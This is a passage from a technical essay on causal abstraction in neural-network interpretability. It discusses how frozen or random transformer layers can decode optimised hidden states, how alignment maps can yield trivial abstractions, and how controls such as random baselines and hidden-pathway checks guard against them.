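- deciding whether up to 60 parentheses balance.

In the version closest to a frozen reader, they also froze the readout, so everything after the embeddings was random. The table gives median test accuracy over ten runs.

| Task | Fitted embeddings and readout, width 1,024 | Fitted embeddings only, width 1,024 | Fitted embeddings and readout, width 16 | All weights fitted, width 16 |
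|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100.0% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Finding a marker's value | 100.0% | 100.0% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100.0% | 100.0% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Balanced parentheses | 100.0% | 100.0% | 87.3% | 100.0% |

Training only the embeddings is enough for three of the four tasks. For the parentheses task, Zhong and Andreas trained fewer than 100,000 parameters and left about 25 million random. The exception is modular addition, where a model trained this way solved 68.3% of the training problems but almost none of the new ones.

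The random models succeeded by confining their hidden states to a few directions in which the random layers already did something useful. In modular addition, ten directions accounted for 72.9% of the variation in the fitted embeddings, compared with 42.0% in a fully trained model. Width matters so much because a wider random network offers more directions to choose from.

Random layers are limited in what they can do. When Zhong and Andreas tried to make random transformers imitate other small transformers, the error rose sharply once the target's hidden states had more than about 12 dimensions. In a memory task with 262,144 arbitrary associations, a random transformer learned 4.5% of them, while a fully trained one of the same size learned 80.5%. On simple children's stories, a random model of width 512 predicted text about as well as a fully trained model of width 32. Random models with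 four layers did worse on the stories than those with two, so adding frozen layers doesn't always make the remaining network more flexible.

Still, the results give reason for caution about evidence from frozen readers. When the later layers add correctly with a fitted encoding, their success may come from the choice of encoding, together with what almost any wide transformer can do. It doesn't show that training taught those layers to add.

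### Programming a fixed transformer with a prompt

Theorists have asked how far this can go if the analyst chooses extra input vectors instead of embeddings. Petrov and colleagues show that a single attention head with fixed weights can approximate any continuous function of one input vector $x$ on a sphere. The analyst places a list of vectors, called a prefix, before the input. Each one holds a location $p_k$ on the sphere and the value $f(p_k)$ that the target function takes there. The head then outputs a weighted average of the values:

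$$u(x) = \frac{\sum_k e^{\lambda\, x \cdot p_k} f(p_k)}{\sum_k e^{\lambda\, x \cdot p_k}}.$$

The weights are largest for locations close to $x$, and $\lambda$ controls how quickly they fall with distance. Suppose the prefix gives the value 1 at 0 degrees on a circle and 0 at 90 degrees. With $\lambda = 10$, an input at 30 degrees gets an output of about 0.97, and an input at 45 degrees gets 0.5. Adding more locations and raising $\lambda$ brings the output as close to the target function as we like. For functions of a whole sequence of $T$ tokens, Petrov and colleagues' construction needs $T + 2$ attention layers.

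Petrov and colleagues designed the fixed weights specifically for this proof, and they consider the version for sequences highly unlikely to arise from training on real data. The guaranteed prefix length is also impractically large. It grows as $\epsilon^{-(10 + 14m + 4m^2)}$, where $\epsilon$ is the allowed error and $m$ is the dimension of the sphere, which must be at least 8. At $m = 8$, halving the allowed error multiplies the length by $2^{378}$, or about $6 \times 10^{113}$. They note that a better proof might reduce this length.

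Hsu and Lai (2026) remove the need for designed weights in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*. They study one attention layer with random weights, including a random embedding and readout, and prove that a suitable prompt almost surely exists for any function that doesn't change too abruptly. They also need far fewer prompt vectors. For a function with bounded slope on an eight-dimensional domain, halving their error bound takes about 32 times as many prompt vectors, ignoring logarithmic factors.

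Other results go further in theory. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs a transformer that can approximate any suitably smooth sequence function when given the right prompt, though Petrov and colleagues point out that its depth grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that there is a single finite transformer that can compute any computable function, given the right prompt.

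These theorems give the analyst more freedom than a test of one hidden state normally does, because the prompt can contain as many vectors as necessary. But a prompt can't change the relative attention a head gives to the tokens of the actual input, as Petrov (2025) describes in *Universal In-context Approximation*. If a head gives two words 60% and 40% of its attention, and an added prompt takes half of the total, the words get 30% and 20%, which is still a ratio of three to two. A prompt can achieve universality only by adding to the head's output. This may explain why prompting works well in practice for some tasks and poorly for others that require new patterns of attention.

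### A whole text in one vector

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measure how much text a frozen language model can decode from a single vector. For each text, they place one vector at the start of the model's input and adjust it with up to 5,000 steps of gradient descent to make the model predict that text. The table shows the longest texts for which the model predicts at least 99% of tokens correctly.

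| Model | Tokens from books | Tokens from random words |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 65 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 139 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 316 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 460 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 792 |

Some of the success with books comes from the model's ability to predict English. For Llama-3.1-8B, the vector added about 1,094 correct tokens to those the model would have predicted anyway. Random words are much harder to predict, so for them the vector must carry most of the information. The theoretical limit is much higher, at about 3,860 tokens, because the vector has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each and a token from Llama's vocabulary takes about 17 bits to specify.

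However, these figures depend on a generous test, in which the model predicts each token from the vector and the correct text up to that point. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) let the model continue from its own predictions instead, so a mistake in the first few tokens is enough to make the rest wrong. For texts of 1,568 tokens, accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B fell from 99.96% to 40.44%. The standard deviation was 48.6 points, almost the largest possible for that average, so most texts must have come out either nearly perfect or nearly all wrong.

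Tarasov and colleagues largely fix this by adding tokens to the target one at a time and continuing only when the model reproduces everything so far. This way, Llama-3.1-8B wrote out an average of 1,438 tokens from one vector without error. Each token requires another pass through the network, though, with the earlier output as part of the input. So, as with the onion code, the reader includes the path from the output back to the input.

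They also measured how the capacity depends on the reader's size. They cut pretrained models down to their first few layers, trained them briefly to repair the damage, and repeated the compression. The more layers they kept, the more text a vector could hold, and wider models could also decode more. This is the most direct evidence that a reader with more layers can extract more from one vector, although the repair training also changed the weights.

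The vectors don't seem to represent text the way the model normally does. Kuratov and colleagues compressed the same text several times from different starting points and got vectors that were often no more alike than vectors for different texts. Points on the line between two successful vectors for the same text produced errors in every case they examined. Tarasov and colleagues found that placing a compressed vector before ordinary questions made the model worse at answering them, even when the original text was also present. When the model had to write its answers rather than choose from a list, its performance collapsed almost completely. Blocking the vector's interactions in the early layers restored its performance. They conclude that the vectors steer the model into reciting a text without giving it information it can use flexibly.

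A crammed vector therefore passes a test that only measures whether the remaining network can produce the right output, but it would fail if the model had to use the text for anything else.

### Trained layers that read too little

Evidence from ordinary inputs, however, suggests that the remaining layers can't always use the information in a hidden state. To complete "The capital of the country where Chopin was born is", the model has to take two steps, or hops: work out that the country is Poland, then recall that Poland's capital is Warsaw. If it identifies Poland only in a late layer, the layers that could have recalled the capital may already have run.

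Biran and colleagues test this explanation in *Hopping Too Late* (2024) with a method called back-patching. They take a hidden state from a later layer, insert it at an earlier layer at the same position, and run the model on from there, which gives the state a second pass through the layers in between. The model then sometimes correctly answers a question it had got wrong.

In these cases, two frozen readers of the same hidden state differ in what they can decode. Suppose the state after layer 25 contains "Poland". The network's remaining layers can't turn it into "Warsaw", but the layers after 10 can if the analyst inserts the state there. A refitted copy of the remaining layers could probably learn to do it, since a single MLP block can look up capitals. The limit here comes from the trained weights rather than from the architecture.

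In the LLaMA models that Biran and colleagues studied, back-patching worked more often at the last token of the question than at the end of the part that describes the first hop. At the last token of LLaMA 2 13B, the successful states tended to come from upper layers, where the model works on the second hop. This fits the idea that the model runs out of layers. But an analyst who tries all of the many pairs of layers will find some successes by luck, so the pattern across layers is better evidence than any one success.

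Csordás, Manning and Potts measured how much models use their layers in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025). *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) extends this work to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained to follow instructions and to reason at length. It finds that models underuse their depth regardless of size, training or task difficulty.

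The study compares directions in the residual stream to see whether a layer contributes something new. It also applies the model's final readout to the hidden states of middle layers to see how early the model's eventual prediction appears. If the prediction is already there two thirds of the way through, the remaining layers are mostly refining it. Both measures are indirect, and the study calls for better validated ones.

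On ordinary inputs, a frozen remainder of 20 layers may decode much less than 20 layers could, which would make it a stricter test than its length suggests. But a layer that contributes little on ordinary text might still respond strongly to an unusual hidden state, and measurements on ordinary text can't rule this out.

### Chosen states and ordinary states

In every experiment where frozen layers decoded something surprising, gradient descent had first adjusted the embeddings or the input vector until the network's output was right. The results show that such states exist and that an optimiser can find them, but not that a model's earlier layers ever produce them. For an ordinary hidden state to hold 1,000 tokens in the way a crammed vector does, training would have had to teach the earlier layers to produce that encoding, and none of these experiments tested whether it had.

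Kuratov and colleagues also had more freedom in their search, because they fitted thousands of new numbers for every text, and each vector only had to work for one text. Zhong and Andreas fitted one set of embeddings for all inputs, and their random transformers solved problems that were not in the training data. An alignment map is more like the second case, because the analyst fits one map and tests it on new pairs of inputs. The random transformers are therefore the more relevant warning for causal abstraction, although an alignment map must be invertible and start from the hidden states that the network already produces.

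In the results for two-hop questions, the network produced the starting states itself, and the frozen layers missed information that those states contained. The same remaining network can therefore be too permissive a reader of states that an analyst has optimised and too strict a reader of its own. The flexibility of the frozen layers becomes a problem when the analyst searches for hidden states that produce a desired output, as in fitting an alignment map. If the analyst leaves the hidden states unchanged, the frozen layers can only give the output that the network would have given anyway.

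## Whether trivial causal abstractions return

Sutter and colleagues prove that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, then under five assumptions any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof covers swaps whose values come from the network's own runs, as they do in distributed alignment search.

### Five assumptions

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for texts and digital images, but not for inputs made of arbitrary real numbers.
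2. Different inputs produce different hidden states at every layer.
3. Every answer is reachable from every layer. For each answer, some hidden state makes the remaining layers strictly prefer it to all others. That state doesn't have to come from a real input.
4. The network is large enough for the algorithm. Each of the algorithm's variables gets its own coordinate, in an order that respects which variables depend on which, and every layer has at least one coordinate to spare.
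5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption almost surely holds for transformers at initialisation, but not for every network. Sutter and colleagues checked it for a small MLP by running 1,280,000 random inputs through the trained network, ten times over, and never found two with the same hidden state. The third assumption can fail in language models, because a readout from a small hidden state to a large vocabulary may be unable to rank some tokens first. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this rarely happens in practice.

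### A proof with four inputs and two outputs

Suppose a network receives one of four subjects, "man", "woman", "men" or "women", and outputs "is" or "are". Its hidden state has two numbers. The first is −1 for singular and 1 for plural, and the second is −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine. The remaining network outputs "are" if the first number is positive and "is" otherwise. It does not use the second number.

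Another algorithm does use gender. It stores the subject's gender in a variable and compares the variable with the gender of the input. It gives the right verb if they agree and the wrong one if they don't. On ordinary inputs they always agree, so the algorithm solves the task. The table shows its answers when the variable takes its value from a source.

| Base | Source "man" | Source "woman" | Source "men" | Source "women" |
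|---|---|---|---|---|
| "man" | is | are | is | are |
| "woman" | are | is | are | is |
| "men" | are | is | are | is |
| "women" | is | are | is | are |

No linear map can make the network match this table. Under a linear map, copying "woman" into "man" and copying "man" into "woman" move the hidden state by opposite amounts. The first number is −1 for both bases, and both swaps should make it positive, but opposite movements can't both raise it.

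An unrestricted map can match the table as follows:

1. Number the subjects from 1 to 4, and let the map send their hidden states to (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). This is possible because the four states are different.
2. Swap the first coordinate. Copying "woman" into "man" gives (2, 1). The first coordinate identifies the source and the second identifies the base, so together they determine the algorithm's answer, which here is "are". No input produces (2, 1), so we can still choose which hidden state it stands for.
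3. Pick a hidden state from which the network answers "are", such as (2, 0), and let the inverse of the map send (2, 1) there. Do the same for the other 11 mixed pairs, with a new hidden state each time. Six of the 12 pairs need "is" and six need "are", and infinitely many states give each answer.

When source and base are the same, the swap returns the original hidden state, from which the network already gives the correct answer. All 16 swaps therefore match the algorithm, and the IIA is 100%. We can extend the map to the rest of the plane while keeping it invertible. The same steps work for any other table with correct answers on its diagonal.

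With infinitely many inputs, the third step needs infinitely many unused hidden states. If an answer strictly beats every other answer at one hidden state, it also does so at every state close enough to that one, and there are uncountably many of these. Countably many inputs allow only countably many swaps, so unused states always remain. For algorithms with several variables, Sutter and colleagues go through the network layer by layer and use the spare coordinates to carry the earlier variables forward.

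The fifth assumption matters little when there are many inputs, because near-perfect matches can exist even for networks that can't do the task. If the network got all four subjects wrong, the four swaps of a subject with itself would fail, but the other 12 could still succeed, for an IIA of 75%. With $N$ inputs, the IIA could be $1 - 1/N$, which is 99.9% for a thousand inputs.

The proof never changes the weights after the hidden state, and the output of those later layers determines whether each swap succeeds. Those layers output "are" for the state (2, 0), as they would for any state with a positive first number. The maps in the proof already make the frozen remaining network give the right output, so requiring this can't exclude trivial abstractions by itself. Excluding them takes a limit on the map or an additional test.

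### Small networks

The theorem says that a suitable map exists, but not that gradient descent can find it or that it will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting. To see what trained maps can do, they used a reversible network, which splits the hidden state into two halves, $p$ and $q$. Each layer takes two steps:

$$p' = p + F(q), \qquad q' = q + G(p').$$

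Here $F$ and $G$ are small neural networks. To undo the layer, we subtract in the opposite order, so $q = q' - G(p')$ and then $p = p' - F(q)$. This works however complicated $F$ and $G$ are. For example, if $F$ squares its input and $G$ triples it, the layer maps (1, 2) to (5, 17). Subtracting then recovers $q = 17 - 15 = 2$ and $p = 5 - 4 = 1$.

They first applied these maps to the task with two pairs, using lists of four real numbers in place of shapes. With linear maps, scores for the two matches showed the familiar substantial drop by the third layer. With a ten-layer reversible map, the scores were close to perfect in all three layers, so an analyst could no longer tell from them where the network stores the matches in an accessible form. In networks with random weights, the most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

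One algorithm, which stores the first item itself rather than whether the first pair matches, scored near 50% even with the reversible map. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on only 1,000 examples, it matched over 99% of them. With 1.28 million examples, it couldn't exceed 55% even on the training data, so the map was probably too small.

The geometry of the hidden states may explain this. Among inputs that agreed on both matches, the two closest states in the third layer were about 0.0003 apart. Among inputs that didn't, they were about 0.015 apart, or 45 times as far. In the input itself, the ratio was only about 2. The network had moved inputs that it treats alike closer together, and a map of limited size has trouble separating them again. Training therefore provides some protection against trivial abstractions, but the theorem implies that a large enough map can overcome it.

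In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained the network to use a particular algorithm, so they knew which one was right. The task involves three pairs, and $A$, $B$ and $C$ stand for whether the first, second and third pair match. The answer is ($A$ and $B$) or ($B$ and $C$), which is logically the same as $B$ and ($A$ or $C$). One algorithm stores the two "and" results and combines them. The other stores $B$ and the result of "$A$ or $C$". The table gives the approximate IIA in the layer where they trained the network to store the variables.

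| Algorithm the network was trained to use | Linear map, right algorithm | Linear map, other algorithm | Reversible map, either algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores "$A$ and $B$" and "$B$ and $C$" | 100% | 75% | almost equal scores |
| Stores $B$ and "$A$ or $C$" | 100% | 65% | 100% |

The linear map picks out the right algorithm both times, while the reversible map can hardly distinguish the two. In the second row, the reversible map must also have used information that was still in the hidden state beyond the variables the network was trained to store. Those variables have the same values when only $A$ and $B$ are true as when only $B$ and $C$ are true, but "$A$ and $B$" is true only in the first case.

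### Language models that can't do the task

Sutter and colleagues then used a version of the task with Mary and John. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should answer "Juana". The algorithm's one variable records whether the giver is the first or the second of the two people introduced. They tested four Pythia models, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and swapped half of the coordinates at the middle layer of each.

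Only the two larger models learned the task, but the reversible maps also made the smaller ones match the algorithm. With random weights, models of all four sizes matched it perfectly. The two smallest models matched it less well after training than before, perhaps because their hidden states concentrate in a few directions late in training. For these models, the search converged only with 64-bit numbers and a higher learning rate, which may mean that the maps depend on very small differences between hidden states.

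The 410M model begins to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage, even before training. A four-layer map did almost as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. Training therefore reduces how complex a map has to be to score well, and this trend is more informative than any single score.

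The search doesn't always succeed. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on five other training runs of the 410M model and found perfect matches in most of them. In one run, the model never learned the task. In another, the model learned the task but they found no good map, which they attribute to poor training of the map rather than to the model.

Most of these experiments tested the maps on new sentences that reused names from training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the reversible map failed on the random 410M model. On the trained model, the reversible map was still perfect and the linear map scored fairly high. A likely explanation is that a trained model has a general way of copying a name from the text, which the map only has to redirect. In a random model, the map has to learn separately which hidden states produce "Juana" and which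 produce "Kristi", so training on those names doesn't teach it which states produce a new one.

Unlike the score with familiar names, this test separates the trained model from the random one. It doesn't show that the non-linear map has found the trained model's own variable. In the experiment with three pairs, flexible maps also worked on new examples for both algorithms, although one of the algorithms was wrong.

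### The size of the map and the size of the reader

If the remaining network's output can't exclude a trivial abstraction, that network's architecture might still limit the map. The rule would be that an analyst could use only maps that the chosen reader could compute. Pythia-410M has 24 layers, so 12 follow its middle layer. Its hidden states have 1,024 numbers, and each MLP block has 4,096 neurons. The reversible maps had a width of 64. If $F$ and $G$ each have one hidden layer of that width, the sizes compare as follows.

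| | Non-linear steps in sequence | Neurons | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer map | 8 | 512 | 0.5 million |
| Eight-layer map | 16 | 1,024 | 1 million |
| One MLP block | 1 | 4,096 | 8.4 million |
| The 12 remaining layers | 12 | 49,152 (in MLPs) | 151 million |

If retrained, the remaining network could probably compute the smaller map. Each step of the map adds a function of one half of the state to the other half. An MLP block can do the same because it also adds its output to the stream, and it needs only 64 of its 4,096 neurons to do so. Pythia runs the attention and MLP blocks of each layer in parallel, so 12 layers provide 12 sequential steps. That is enough for the four-layer map, which needs eight. The eight-layer map needs 16, but the much wider blocks may make up for the shortfall.

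If the rule allows any map that the remaining network could compute after retraining, it probably allows the trivial abstractions that Sutter and colleagues found in random models again. This is an estimate from the sizes of the networks, not an experimental result, and it ignores the rescaling before each block and the exact shape of the neurons' response. The rule would also become stricter at later layers for no good reason. After layer 20, only four steps remain, enough for a two-layer map but not a four-layer one.

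One MLP block is harder to judge. It has four times as many neurons as the eight-layer map, but it uses them all at once. The example with four subjects shows why this can matter. With a single step, $p' = p + F(q)$, a swap of $p'$ changes the base's first half by

$$\left[p_s + F(q_s)\right] - \left[p_b + F(q_b)\right],$$

where $s$ stands for the source and $b$ for the base. Exchanging source and base reverses the sign, so copying "woman" into "man" and copying "man" into "woman" still move the state by opposite amounts. The argument against linear maps therefore applies to this map too, however many neurons $F$ has.

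A second step removes the obstacle. Let $p$ be the number for singular or plural and $q$ the number for gender. We choose $F(-1) = 0$ and $F(1) = 0.5$, which makes $p'$ equal to −1, −0.5, 1 and 1.5 for the four subjects in order. We set $G$ to 0, 3, 10 and 30 at those values. Copying $p'$ from "woman" into "man" then gives $p' = -0.5$ and leaves $q' = -1$. Undoing the second step gives $q = -1 - 3 = -4$. No subject has this value, so we can still choose $F(-4)$. We set it to −1.5, so undoing the first step gives $p = -0.5 + 1.5 = 1$, and the network outputs "are".

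The other 11 mixed swaps also lead to distinct unused values of $q$, so we can set $F$ separately for each. $F$ has to pass through 14 chosen points and $G$ through four, which takes 13 ReLU neurons for $F$ and three for $G$. A two-step map with 16 neurons can therefore match the network to the gender algorithm, or to any other algorithm for this task, while a one-step map can't match the gender algorithm at any width.

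The obstacle may be weaker in a language model. A hidden state with 1,024 numbers can move in more directions, and opposite movements may both lead the later layers to the desired answer. Sutter and colleagues also found that wider one-layer maps scored better in the small networks. A single wide block may therefore allow some trivial abstractions, but probably fewer than the retrained remainder. They did not try a more direct test, which would be to fit a map with one step of 4,096 neurons to a random Pythia model.

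Freezing the network's weights would limit the analyst much more. If each coordinate for the variable has to be a linear readout of the hidden state and the next MLP block's neurons, the analyst fits 5,120 weights per coordinate and can't change what the neurons respond to. A readout of this size can still assign arbitrary values to about 5,000 states, so the test needs many more examples than that. If the readout comes after the whole remaining network, also frozen, it can use only the information left at the end, which may be little more than the answer.

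### Scoring a swap at the next layer

Scoring the swap one layer later instead of at the output also makes the test stricter. After a swap at layer 12, the state after layer 13 would have to contain the right value of the algorithm's next variable. To check this, the analyst needs a second alignment map that specifies which states at layer 13 stand for which values.

If the analyst can choose the second map freely, the test gets easier. Suppose the next layer turns the 16 swapped states from the example into 16 different states. The analyst can use the second map to label each one with the value that the algorithm requires, so the frozen layer only has to keep the states distinct. At the output, the analyst can't choose the labels this way, because "is" can't be counted as "are".

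The same freedom exists in causal abstraction more generally. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that an abstraction carries over when we re-describe the network with an invertible map, and that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions doesn't reveal where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. To locate them, the analyst has to divide the network's variables into separate groups, one for each variable of the algorithm and one for the unused variables. But if the analyst can re-describe every layer first, the groups may not correspond to any natural part of the network.

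The next layer is therefore a better test only if the analyst fixes its map in advance. For example, the analyst could name particular neurons in the next block that should respond, before fitting the map for the current layer. A swap that only produces the desired final answer might then fail the test. But the analyst would need independent evidence about what those neurons do, which isn't available for most variables.

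### Variables that are easy to read but hard to write

A reader only has to extract a variable, while an intervention also has to write a new value into the hidden state. Writing uses the inverse of the map, which a limit on reading may leave unrestricted.

In the example with four subjects, gender is the second number of the hidden state. We could use a map that is linear on all four real states, with coordinates $u = h_2$ for gender and $w = h_1 + h_2/2$ to distinguish the subjects. The subjects have the coordinates (−1, −1.5), (1, −0.5), (−1, 0.5) and (1, 1.5), and any reader, even a linear one, can recover gender from them. But copying a feminine value into "man" gives (1, −1.5), which no subject has. An unrestricted inverse can send this point to any unused state from which the network outputs "are". There are only four such mixed points, and the false claim about gender depends entirely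 on where the inverse sends them.

Later layers can read gender from ordinary hidden states, so testing whether they can would not reveal this. A limit on the map must also cover unusual states, and it must apply in both directions. The reversible networks satisfy this automatically, because undoing a layer takes the same amount of computation as applying it. An ordinary MLP block doesn't, because it may give the same output for different inputs.

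The BlueDot network shows a milder form of the problem. It stores the country feature as the size of a number and the food feature as its sign. To change the size from 1 to 2 without changing the food feature, an analyst has to know whether to write 2 or −2. A reader that extracts only the country feature discards the sign, so the map must keep the sign too.

An inverse can also magnify small errors. If a map shrinks one direction by a factor of 1,000, inverting it turns an error of 0.01 in the new coordinates into an error of 10 in the hidden state. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) rules out such stretching by defining representation in terms of linear maps out of a hidden layer and back into it, neither of which may lengthen any vector. Such a condition applies to writing to the layer as well as reading from it, but it also brings back the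 restriction to linear maps that more flexible maps were supposed to avoid.

### Deciding case by case

Sutter and colleagues think analysts have to decide case by case how to restrict the map. They suggest using linear maps if there is good reason to believe that a network encodes a feature linearly. Otherwise, the analyst has to trade the map's accuracy against its complexity. In Pythia-410M, the linear maps' scores rose with the model's own performance, while the eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout. Sutter and colleagues find it tempting to take this as support for linear encodings, but they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so even linear maps may have learned part of the task.

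Later work by Sutter and colleagues weakens the case for treating linear maps as a safe default, since parasite features can appear with those too. In *Parasite Features*, they still encourage researchers to try flexible maps when simpler ones fail, provided they carefully check whether the causal path they find is spurious. This seems reasonable, but it makes avoiding spurious results depend on those checks rather than on the choice of map.

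*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* connects the choice of map to the broader question of which operations on a system should count as evidence that it implements an algorithm. Neuroscientists disagree in a similar way about the linear maps they fit between brain activity and computational models. Some consider arbitrary linear maps too permissive, while others consider them unnecessarily restrictive.

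The paper also mentions a language model trained on the board game Othello, where the need for a non-linear map may have come from the choice of variable. Early probes that classified each square as black, white or empty were accurate only if they were non-linear. Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes work if the labels are "mine", "theirs" and "empty", from the point of view of the player to move. Whether a piece is black is an XOR of whose piece it is and whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't compute an XOR.

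## Tests that exclude gerrymandered encodings whatever the reader's length

Neither a short reader nor a long one reliably excludes gerrymandered encodings. Other tests work with a reader of any length and put conditions on the alignment map or the hidden states it produces.

### Control tasks and untrained networks

Hewitt and Liang used random labels to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) apply the same idea to interventions. They test Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks. Each intervention swaps a single direction of the hidden state, and its score is the natural logarithm of the factor by which it changes the odds. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 0.9 and "are" 0.1, and a swap reverses these. The odds of "are" rise from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81, so the score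 is about 4.4.

The control task keeps the two classes of sentence but replaces the answers with arbitrary words. In a task on gender, "dog" replaces "he" and "give" replaces "she". The model has no reason to connect gender with these words, so any effect probably comes from the method. Selectivity is again the difference between the scores on the original task and the control task.

| Model | Distributed alignment search, real task | Linear probe, real task | Distributed alignment search, selectivity | Linear probe, selectivity |
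|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 7.60 | 2.70 | 2.87 | 2.86 |
| Pythia-410M | 10.24 | 3.69 | 3.96 | 4.20 |
| Pythia-1B | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.34 | 4.24 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.48 | 3.79 |

On the real tasks, the direction found by distributed alignment search has almost three times the effect of a probe's direction. This advantage disappears once we subtract the control score, and in the larger models the probe does better. (A probe's selectivity, its real score minus its control score, can exceed its real score because its swaps sometimes move the arbitrary words the wrong way.) The probe learns only which class each sentence belongs to, so it finds the same direction whatever the answers are. Distributed alignment search trains against the model's output, so it can search for a new direction that leads to the arbitrary words "dog" and "give".

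This control exposes methods that can force almost any output, but it may miss parasite features. Pythia-1b has a strong direction for choosing between "is" and "are" but may not have an equally strong one for "dog" and "give". A map that makes gender control the verb could therefore score much higher on "is" and "are" than on "dog" and "give". A better control here would keep the verbs and change the variable. If gender controls the verb just as well as grammatical number does, a high score for number is weak evidence.

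Another baseline is to repeat the search on a network with random weights. The reversible maps of Sutter and colleagues fail this test because they match untrained language models perfectly. Distributed alignment search, which uses linear maps, also found some effect at every stage when Arora and colleagues followed Pythia-1b through training, including before training began. A score has to be well above this baseline to count as evidence that the network learned the variable. But parasites can rely on directions that appear only during training, so a low score on the untrained network doesn't rule them out. Both baselines require at least one more search for each result.

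### States that the network never produces

The proof that any algorithm can match any network uses a map that sends swapped coordinates to hidden states that no input produces. An analyst might therefore accept only swaps that lead to natural states, those the network reaches on ordinary inputs.

Most interventions would fail this requirement. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that only a box aligned with the coordinates contains every such combination of its points. The paper also finds that three common methods, including distributed alignment search, produce unnatural states in practice.

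Swaps of genuine variables can also produce unnatural states. If the hidden state at "keys" holds both the word's identity and its number, changing only the number gives a state for a singular "keys", which no sentence produces. A ban on all unnatural states would exclude this swap too, so the paper distinguishes harmless departures from pernicious ones.

A departure $v$ is harmless to a function $\psi$ if adding it to any natural state $x$ makes no difference:

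$$\psi(x + v) = \psi(x) \quad \text{for every natural } x.$$

The analyst has to choose $\psi$, which can be the next weight matrix or all the later layers, and so must still decide which computation counts as the reader. A departure that changes the next layer's result but not the network's output is harmless if $\psi$ is the whole remaining network, but not if $\psi$ is the next layer. The opposite is true of a departure that only a later block reads.

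A pernicious departure activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that stays inactive on natural inputs. In the paper's example, three ReLU neurons read a state of four numbers, and the network outputs A if any of them is active and B otherwise. The third neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$, which is 0 for every natural state. The analyst takes a B state, (0, 0, 1, 0), and adds the average A state minus the average B state, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The result is (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third neuron outputs 0.5 and the other two output 0, so the network outputs A, as the analyst hoped, but only because of a neuron that is never active on natural inputs.

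One remedy is to train the map to keep swapped states close to natural ones. For each swap, the analyst averages natural states in which the algorithm's variables have the intended values, and penalises the swapped state's distance from that average. In a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought swapped states closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. In a small artificial task, maps trained with only a version of this penalty also worked better on classes they hadn't seen. However, hidden pathways may remain even when the distance is shorter.

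The method also needs natural examples of each combination of values. In the algorithm that compares a stored gender with the gender of the input, the two disagree only after a swap, so those combinations have no natural examples. We could instead require only that each swapped state lie close to some natural state with the right answer, but an unrestricted map can always satisfy that. In the example with four subjects, the state for "women" is (1, 1), and the network outputs "are" whenever the first number is positive. The map could therefore send the six swaps that need "are" to (1.01, 1), (1.02, 1) and so on up to (1.06, 1), and send the other six close to the state for "woman", and the false match would stay perfect.

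### Checking the later neurons

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether distance from natural states identifies misleading swaps. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stay inactive on every sentence in the benchmark, so the models answer as before, but an intervention can activate them. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to see which interventions depended on them.

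Among interventions that produced the right answer, Liu and Chen measured how well each test identifies those that needed a planted pathway. On a task with "he" and "she", the distance to the nearest natural state scored between 0.21 and 0.46, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The interventions that needed the pathway were therefore usually closer to natural states than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the answer, while a genuine success often takes a larger change.

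Their own test records the range of each MLP neuron in the later layers over natural runs that end in the same answer. It then repeats the intervention while holding each of these neurons within its range, and measures how much of the model's preference for the answer disappears. In the example with three neurons, the third neuron's natural range contains only 0, so holding it there removes the whole effect and the test detects the hidden pathway.

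This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their ranges. It did worse when each neuron stayed within its range but the combination was unusual, scoring 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. A version that also checks combinations scored 0.73 to 0.85 in most of these cases, but stayed at chance for pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B.

The results also show why trained maps need such checks. On the pronoun task, when distributed alignment search could use a pathway of the more visible kind, 81% to 100% of its successes relied mainly on it. After Liu and Chen added a penalty for unusual activity in GPT-2's later layers, that share fell from at least 98.5% to below 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

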